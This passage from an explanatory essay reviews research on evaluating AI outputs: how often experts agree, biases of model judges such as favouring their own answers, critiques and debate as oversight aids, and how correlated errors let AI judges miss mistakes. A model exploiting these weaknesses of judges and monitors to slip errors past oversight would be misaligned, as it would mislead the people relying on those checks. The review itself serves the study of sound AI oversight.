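| Lay users | High-fibre foods, price comparisons | Diagrams for visual learners |
| Model | Possible substitutes for the cereal | Clear reasoning for each step |

A sugary cereal with plenty of fibre would meet the lay users' criteria and the model's, but not the dietitians'. The dietitians also noticed when a request lacked information. When someone asked about weight-loss diets, three of the five wanted the model to ask about the person's goals.

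But the experts overlooked things too. Lay users asked for short answers and a summary in plain language, and only the model considered whether the wording suited the pupil's school year. The study was small, and it compared the criteria without testing whether they helped anyone catch more errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a more direct test, RubricBench, in which replacing a model's criteria with experts' made judges about 27% more accurate.

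Experts' criteria aren't always better, though. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes finance rubrics with guidance from experts. Three analysts compared its rubrics with experts' own for 45 questions from three benchmarks, without knowing which was which. The experts' rubrics won mainly on two of the benchmarks, while all three analysts preferred the system's on the third. Some of the experts' rubrics also contained confirmed errors, which is a problem for benchmarks that treat experts' rubrics as ground truth.

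### When experience produces expertise

Years in a job don't guarantee good judgement. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that good judgement depends on the task as well as the person. He found that livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, accountants and mathematicians performed well, but stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and university admissions officers performed poorly. Experts did better when their task was repetitive, predictable and easy to break into parts, when they got feedback, and when they judged things rather than people's behaviour. Physicians, nurses and auditors were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

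Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues.
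- People can learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. People who make long-term political forecasts meet neither, and one long study found that experts' forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but didn't wash hands between patients, and so made the predictions come true by spreading the disease.

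An expert's confidence is an unreliable sign that a judgment is right, because a hunch based on skill feels the same as one that isn't. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

Experts who judge AI outputs meet these two conditions only some of the time. An accountant who checks a model's accounts has often seen bookkeeping mistakes come to light, but a doctor who grades a chatbot's advice never finds out whether it would have helped the patient. Most experts have also practised on human mistakes, and a model may make different ones. However, the conditions apply to intuition, and an expert who spends two hours redoing the calculations isn't relying on it.

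### How often experts agree on professional work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on whole pieces of professional work, such as a legal memo or a sales forecast. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from models and a human professional.

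A verdict counts as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If two experts give verdicts H₁ and H₂, their agreement is

A = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Opposite verdicts therefore score 0, and a tie paired with a win scores 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8%.

How good that level of agreement is depends on how often the models won. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human's 39% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people voting at random in that proportion would agree about 52% of the time. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so random voters would agree about 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed most about the weaker models, but much of that agreement could be chance. They say kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, suits these three-valued scores less well, but weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores like these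 and would have helped.

A second review of the verdicts gave similar results. Other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's, and in 23% of their ratings they thought the model's work was better. Most often they called it acceptable but weaker, and they rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic.

The expert graders also took appearance into account. Claude Opus 4.1, which came first overall, did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Counting appearance may be fair, since a client has to read the slides, but it means that an expert's preference reflects more than correctness.

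The graders also had a stake in the result, because they were comparing AI models with people in their own line of work. Hiding the labels helped only partly, since OpenAI's models, for example, used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The study doesn't measure whether professional loyalty affected the verdicts, but any effect wasn't overwhelming, as the graders rated Claude's work at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time.

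Cost is a more certain problem. On average, an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages, while doing the task took 404 minutes, worth $361. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, which would cost about $170,000 at $86 per comparison. The real cost may be lower, since graders were probably faster on tasks they had seen before, or higher, since people this experienced usually earn more than the median.

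### How often physicians agree

Experts give a simpler verdict in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health questions. A physician reads a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, nearly all with two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were passes, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

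Agreement was worse on a question where expertise should count most. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, give the figures for 5,105 cases in which two clinicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors:

| Clinicians' verdicts | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no error | 3,396 | 67% |
| Only one found an error | 1,258 | 25% |
| Both found an error | 451 | 9% |

These counts give a kappa of about 0.26. When one clinician reported an error, the other reported one only 42% of the time. Either many clinicians missed real errors or many objected to correct statements, and the data can't show which. Both explanations suggest that being a qualified expert isn't enough to make someone a reliable judge.

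Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing the harshest and most generous graders would barely help. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the request was ambiguous or lacked context, but on only 13% where it was clear, even if the medicine was uncertain. Better-written test questions should therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

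Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed because they were judging outside their own speciality. Their test was weak, though, since they had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases that person had graded. Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. This can't be measured in HealthBench because no physician judged the same case twice, but in a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined the same breast biopsies repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells) only 53% of the time.

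One remedy is to have experts settle their disagreements. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians judged each criterion and a further review resolved the disputes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their original verdicts scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the final ones. These scores are inflated because the final verdicts were partly the physicians' own. The extra review also adds to the cost.

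### Why some benchmarks report much higher agreement

Figures from other fields range from almost perfect to poor. *PRBench* (2025) covers law and finance, *FrontierFinance* (2026) covers long financial tasks, and *MedSkillAudit* (2026) covers "skills", packaged instructions that help AI agents do medical research.

| Benchmark | What the experts judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Whether criteria written by other experts were clear and valid | 93.9% agreement |
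| *FrontierFinance* | Models' financial work, using a shared rubric | Correlation of 0.986 between graders |
| *MedSkillAudit* | The quality of 75 skills | Weighted kappa of 0.27 and an average gap of 13.8 points |

The experts in *PRBench* had the easiest job, since approving a sensible criterion takes less judgement than deciding whether a long answer meets it. In *FrontierFinance*, the rubric already specified what would earn points. The graders rarely disagreed about whether the numbers were right, but they disagreed more often about whether a spreadsheet would be easy to check and maintain. Correlation also ignores differences in leniency, so a grader who gives every output ten points fewer than a colleague does will still correlate perfectly with that colleague. The two experts in *MedSkillAudit* had no agreed examples to guide their scoring, and they gave the same rank to only 28 of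 the 75 skills.

This suggests that experts agree well when the judgement is broken into small, definite questions, and often poorly when they have to give an overall opinion. Some of the reliability that people tend to credit to expertise comes from a good rubric. A rubric that leaves out what matters can also make experts agree on the wrong thing.

### Answers that go beyond what experts know

If experts' opinions are the ground truth, a model loses marks when it is right and the experts are wrong. Kaul and Khurshid object to medical benchmarks for this reason. They point out that doctors have limited ways to learn which treatments work because they never see what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, which in Kahneman and Klein's terms makes the feedback incomplete.

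Experts may also grade more conventionally than they work. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built on clinicians' criteria, and found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. These percentages measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the suspicion that doctors rely more on standard guidance when they grade answers than when they treat patients.

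In one of their examples, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, and an AI service that follows guidelines recommended more of her diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. Her physician realised that another of her medicines was causing the swelling, replaced it and reduced the diuretic, which worked. A grader who went by the guidelines might have preferred the AI's plan. Kaul and Khurshid want benchmarks to use the outcomes of real treatments instead, where such data exist.

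The objection has less force when an answer comes with reasons that an expert can follow. Kahneman and Klein note that other grandmasters couldn't find the patterns that former world chess champion Garry Kasparov saw, but could recognise that he was right once someone led them through the moves. Experts can judge work beyond their own ability in this way if they can check each step. A treatment plan is different, because sound reasoning doesn't guarantee that the patient will recover.

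### Which expert should a non-expert believe?

Someone who consults two experts may get two verdicts, as happened in more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert too. The philosopher lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
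- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what those who can assess expertise think of them, including through qualifications
- signs of self-interest or bias
- their track records

Suppose two accountants disagree about whether a model's sales report counts returned orders twice. The shop owner can't follow the accounting, so the arguments don't directly give the owner a reason to believe either accountant. But the owner may notice that one accountant answers every objection while the other keeps ignoring them. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of who knows more. The evidence is weak, because a practised speaker can sound well informed without being so. Fluency makes AI answers hard to judge for the same reason.

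Counting supporters can also mislead when their opinions aren't independent, a problem that affects juries too. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so a thousand of them add no weight to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that relying on the number of supporters is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add weight. For instance, if ten doctors defer to a colleague after years of watching that colleague's patients recover, their deference is evidence that the colleague is good.

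Outsiders can assess self-interest more easily. They don't need to understand AI evaluation to see why a company that sells expert judgements might find fault with free ones. But a self-interested expert can still be right, and both experts may be self-interested.

A track record is useful when the novice can check it. If one accountant predicts that the bank statement will show a single refund where the report shows two, the owner can simply look at the statement. The record has to be at the same kind of task, though, because experts can be skilled at some tasks in their field and not others, which is called fractionated expertise. Many expert verdicts can't be checked this easily, so the owner has to rely on qualifications, reputation and manner. Judging these takes some knowledge of the field, such as which qualifications are hard to get and whether a confident reply has answered the objection.

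## The case for AI models as judges and as helpers

The strongest argument for using AI models as judges is that a single model has some knowledge of accounting, pharmacology, contract law and Python, which is more fields than any one person can master. A shop owner who can't tell which accountant to believe could ask a model. Models also take less time and money than experts. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, while a model can read the same files in a few minutes at a small fraction of the cost. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that models don't get tired, and that in some studies they have done better than crowdworkers.

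A model can judge an answer itself, or it can help a person judge by pointing out flaws or arguing for and against the answer. A model that acts as the judge has to be right, but when it helps a person, it may be enough that the person can check what it points out.

### How a model judge works

The judge is usually an ordinary chatbot model with special instructions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of the method and described three versions:

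- In pairwise comparison, the model reads a request and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie.
- In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score.
- In reference-guided grading, it also gets a correct solution to compare with the answer.

A prompt for comparing two reports on the shop's sales would contain the owner's request, the reports labelled A and B, a few sentences on what makes a report good, and the format for the verdict. With a rubric, the prompt would instead list criteria such as "counts each returned order once". The model would mark each criterion as met or not, and a program would add up the points.

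The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as more models are ranked, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developers replace the judge with a newer model.

The order of the answers can also change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each of their questions to get a pair of similar answers, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

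| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever came first | Favoured whichever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |

These are old models, and the test was deliberately hard, with some pairs that even people would struggle to tell apart. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Choosing the order at random takes less computation and evens out the bias over thousands of comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

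Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward longer ones. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) correct for length after the judging. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length, then use it to estimate how often each AI model would have won if the lengths had been equal. The correction raised the correlation between their ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters have their own stylistic tastes. Some long answers are also better because they contain more, so this kind of correction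 can remove a real difference in quality.

AI judges may also favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to be sure of the cause. The same tendency matters more in Lu and colleagues' experiments, because it led models to accept wrong answers.

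Seeing the answer it is judging can also mislead an AI judge. GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. In one small test, it did so in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to reason step by step before giving its verdict, and to 3 when it had a reference solution. But someone has to supply that solution, and nobody has one for new research or a real shop's accounts.

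### Agreement on chat and on specialist work

Much of the popularity of model judges comes from one result in the same study. Its benchmark, MT-bench, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from role play to maths, and Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes on the answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues showed that the surface form of the answers alone is enough to match about two thirds of the MT-bench votes, so some of GPT-4's agreement may have come from favouring the same kinds of presentation as people do.

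Results from chat don't carry over reliably to other tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets that already had human judgments into a benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, and tested 11 models on it. The models matched the human judgments well on some datasets and badly on others, and agreement depended on the quality being judged. The models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more on text written by people than on text written by machines. Both findings count against the usual reason for using a model as a judge, which is to get something like an expert's opinion of another model's output.

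In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared a model judge with human experts. They wrote 25 requests in dietetics and 25 in mental health, covering subjects such as food allergies and depression. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers in their own fields, and the model compared the same pairs. Both the experts and the model gave an overall preference and answered narrower questions, such as which response was more accurate or better suited to the person asking. The researchers also tried telling the model to act as an expert.

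On overall preference, the model agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Two judges choosing at random would agree on half of the pairs, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.28 if each judge picked the first and second answers equally often. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts should stay in the process. That seems reasonable for health advice, but the model's agreement rates mean little without the matching rates between human experts, and 68% isn't obviously lower than two dietitians would reach. In GDPval, two experts from the same occupation agreed about 71% of the time, although the tasks differed from those in this study and ties were allowed.

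### A test for replacing people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed their alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to make exactly this comparison. Instead of asking whether agreement with people is high enough, it asks whether the model would be a better choice than recruiting another person, given that the model is cheaper. It needs at least three human judges and between 50 and 100 items that they have all judged. With judges A, B and C, it works like this:

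1. Set A aside and treat B and C as the standard.
2. For each item, work out how well A's verdict matches those of B and C, and do the same for the model's verdict.
3. Find the share of items on which the model did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's share to reflect the extra cost of a person. If the model's share is higher than the result by more than chance would explain, the model beats A.
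5. Repeat the steps with B set aside and then with C. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The suggested allowance is 0.1 if the people are crowdworkers and 0.2 if they are experts, whose time costs more.

Suppose there are 100 items. The model matches B and C better than A does on 5, A matches them better on 7, and the other 88 are ties. The model therefore does at least as well as A on 93 items, and A does at least as well as the model on 95. An allowance of 0.1 lowers the share the model has to beat from 95% to 85%, and the model exceeds that by eight points. If its true share were only 85%, a margin this large would occur about 1% of the time, so the model counts as beating A even though it did slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues average the model's share over all three people to get the average advantage probability, which they use to compare model judges.

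The test is clearly better than quoting an agreement rate and calling it high, but it gets easier as the people disagree more. When B and C disagree about whether an output passes, A and the model each match one of them, so the item is a tie, and more ties make the test easier. If all three people were guessing, a model that guessed would pass too. Anyone using the test should therefore first check that the people agree well beyond chance. The test also can't detect a mistake that the people and the model share, because the people's verdicts are the standard.

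Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, with human judges ranging from crowdworkers to experts. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. However, they tried six models and four kinds of prompt, so there were up to 24 chances to pass on each dataset. Putting worked examples in the prompt generally helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several verdicts didn't help as much.

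### Model judges that agree with one another

Human verdicts are expensive, so researchers often check a model judge against other models. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives a reason to treat agreement between model judges with caution. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored texts that 32 models had written for 100 tasks, from fiction to finance. The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the correlation for individual texts was only 0.72. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models but still be doubtful as a guide to any one answer. The ranking was also easier to agree on because some of the models had not been trained to follow instructions and wrote very badly.

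One text was a pitch to investors for a Chinese company that would sell after-school tutoring for profit. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None of them mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

To test whether such agreement came from shared knowledge or shared shortcuts, Song and colleagues had each judge list relevant knowledge about the kind of text and biases that might affect its scoring, then turn the list into a rubric for the task before scoring. On the pitch, Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts by one of the strongest models and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by another.

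The effect differed by field. Correlations rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, where professional standards exist, and fell by 0.06 in literature. The changes in finance and politics were between these extremes. Song and colleagues infer that knowledge makes judges agree more where a field has settled standards and exposes real differences of taste where it doesn't. This is plausible, but the overall fall is much larger than the fall in any of these five fields, so the pattern needs confirming. The judges may also have agreed less because each was now measuring something different. In a related comparison, the correlation was about 0.24 when every judge wrote its own rubric and about 0.62 when they all used the same five headings, such as style and structure, but wrote their own criteria.

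The study included no human verdicts, so it can't show that the new scores were more accurate. The tutoring pitch does show that judge models from three companies can agree for the same bad reason, and that a model may fail to use a fact available to it until the instructions require it to look for that fact.

### Judging research proposals

Questions on which experts struggle to agree are a harder test for AI judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge proposals for experiments in their field, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because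 someone had misread the proposal.

After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% on the preferences that researchers called strong. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of them. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the leaders on general tests of task performance, so skill at doing tasks may not carry over to judging which ones are worth doing.

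The two percentages give only a rough comparison between models and people. The 77% comes from taking one researcher's score for each proposal in a pair and checking which was higher, even when no researcher had scored both. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The researchers had also discussed the proposals, while the models answered alone. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

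Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But the researchers' preferences are not ground truth in the way a correct sum is, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded.

### Critiques and debate

A model whose verdicts aren't good enough may still help a person reach better ones, most simply by writing a critique, a list of the flaws it finds in an output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. People who used it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist than the model did by itself.

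A critic can still mislead a non-expert by inventing a flaw, and debate is an attempt to deal with this. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decide between them. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side would tend to win. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them.

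Early results with people were less encouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each of two answers, along with extracts from the text. They did no better than people who saw only the extracts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results by having models debate over several rounds. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and a program marked the genuine quotations. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

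The genuine quotations may have mattered as much as the arguing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models in place of human judges. Debate consistently beat a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It was clearly better than no help mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as maths, where the judge lacked ability rather than information.

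More recently, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions about which people already have opinions. Participants judged Covid-19 claims about ten percentage points more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. As in the earlier experiments, a single adviser that may be wrong is a low standard to beat, although consulting one is fairly close to how people use chatbots.

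### Explanations and false trust

Most users never see a debate. They see an answer with an explanation or a summary of the model's reasoning. Palod and colleagues' experiment with entrance-exam problems, in which half of the AI's answers were wrong, compares these with a simple form of debate. Each of its five groups of 25 people saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
- an explanation arguing that the answer was right
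- arguments both for and against the answer
- the full reasoning that the model had produced before answering
- a summary of that reasoning, which is roughly what commercial chatbots show

Palod and colleagues measure "false trust", the share of a person's accepted answers that are wrong. The table also gives the false acceptance rate under "Wrong answers accepted".

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | False trust |
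|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 41% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% | 44% |

According to the study's introduction, full reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in the results, false trust was highest with no explanation. Full reasoning and one-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was wrong.

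People accepted clearly fewer wrong answers only when they saw arguments on both sides, and they then also accepted more right ones. This is the study's most promising result, but it is small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53% and 47% is about six verdicts and could easily be chance. No group was right more than about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

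Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with false trust in brackets.

| What people saw | Knew it | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80% (29%) | 47% (51%) | 47% (54%) |
| Argument for | 77% (33%) | 61% (37%) | 51% (54%) |
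| Arguments for and against | 62% (29%) | 64% (36%) | 57% (46%) |
| Full reasoning | 64% (33%) | 62% (41%) | 59% (44%) |
| Summary of reasoning | 79% (21%) | 52% (45%) | 57% (48%) |

People who knew the solution needed no help, and some kinds of help may have led them to abandon it. Arguments for and against helped the middle group most, who could perhaps recognise a good objection but not think of it themselves. Palod and colleagues also recommend these arguments for people who couldn't solve the problem, but the full reasoning did slightly better for that group on both measures. Splitting 25 people's verdicts three ways leaves small numbers, so a gap of a few points between two conditions means very little. The wider gap between those who knew the solution and those who didn't is easier to believe, and no explanation brought the second group near 80%.

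People were also poor judges of which help was useful. They rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind, and the full reasoning only 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Failing to follow the reasoning seems to have made them suspicious, which helped in a test where half the answers were wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, the same suspicion would make them reject good answers.

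Evidence that people can inspect may be more useful than any explanation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 208 crowdworkers looked at a model's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Most named the documents as their most useful source, whether or not they also saw an explanation and whether or not the model was right. Those who trusted the model more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents.

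This is what people said helped them, but the exam study shows that people can be wrong about what helps. Convenience probably mattered too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the sources were links to other websites, and people opened any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. Documents also help only with questions that a document can settle, which excludes whether line seven of a new proof follows from line six. Later sections cover models that grade proofs, explanations attached to tests of code, and lists of alternative data analyses.

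### When the helper makes the same mistake

The main objection to this is that it is circular. If we don't trust a model's answer, why trust another model's opinion of it? Both have probably learned from much of the same text and may have picked up the same errors.

The more errors an AI judge shares with the model it evaluates, the fewer it will catch. Suppose a model gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong, and a judge normally misses one error in five. If their errors are independent, two wrong answers get through. But if five of the ten come from a mistake the judge also makes, it will miss all five and one of the other five, so six get through. Adding a second judge that makes the same mistake would catch hardly any more.

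Models do share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one large set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, independent judges will become harder to find just as people become less able to check the work themselves.

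Lu and colleagues found that using a judge from another company helps, but the three judges of the tutoring pitch came from different companies and all missed the same fact. The exam study used two closely related models from one company, DeepSeek. R1 wrote the answers, and V3 wrote the arguments for and against them. An argument against the answer may still be useful, because the instructions require V3 to look for a weakness even if it would otherwise rate the answer as sound.

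The objection applies fully to a model that gives the verdict itself, but less to a helper whose claims a person can check. If a model flags two orders that appear twice in the sales report, the shop owner can look them up, and it doesn't matter how the model found them or whether it is usually right. If it reports no problems, the owner has nothing to look up, and the reassurance is only as reliable as the model's ability to detect the error. A model that would have counted the returned orders twice itself is unlikely to detect that mistake in the report.

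## Mathematics: telling a right solution from a wrong one

How much a judge of mathematics needs to know depends on whether the model has produced a final answer, a written proof or a formal proof.

- A final answer is a short result, such as a number or a formula. Anyone with the answer key can mark it.
- A written proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical language. The judge has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before, which takes training in the field.
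- A formal proof is an argument in a computer language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Running the program takes no mathematics, but someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem was supposed to mean.

A user can test a delivery-date function on a few orders, but trying examples can't prove that a mathematical claim holds for every number. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A non-expert who tried only the first 40 values would find nothing wrong with a "proof" that the formula always gives a prime.

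### Final answers

A program that compares expressions can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers with the answer key in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They checked 800 of its verdicts against human graders' verdicts. Gemini accepted one of the 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of the 525 right ones.

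MathArena, a website that tests models on mathematics, used a conventional program to check answers until August 2026. By then, harder problems had made the program unreliable, and a model judge replaced it. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run the site, report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the model judge gives the correct verdict on 99.65% of earlier answers.

Marking final answers is close to a solved problem, provided the answer key is right. Most of the expertise goes into preparing the key. MathArena takes its questions from results in new research papers. Models choose and check the candidate questions, but a person still spends about a day reviewing each monthly edition.

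Wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails for almost any other fraction. Luong and colleagues point out that guessing the answer to an olympiad problem is often much easier than deriving it.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach a correct final answer through flawed reasoning. For 112 problems from MathArena, people checked the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer scores. When the proof also had to be correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8% and o3's by nearly 30%, leaving only 59.5% of o3's answers with a valid proof. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but final-answer scores can't show whether they do.

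### How well olympiad veterans judge proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of them at high-school level. Over four weeks, 13 people marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. All of them had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They had the official solution where one existed, gave a reason for each verdict and could decline to judge a proof they found too convoluted. After a pilot on about 300 proofs, the researchers clarified the instructions, which covered what a correct proof could leave out. Overall, 43% of the proofs were correct.

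About 10% of the proofs went to a second judge, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of them. If those proofs resembled the rest, their agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.80, far above the 0.36 for physicians in HealthBench. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

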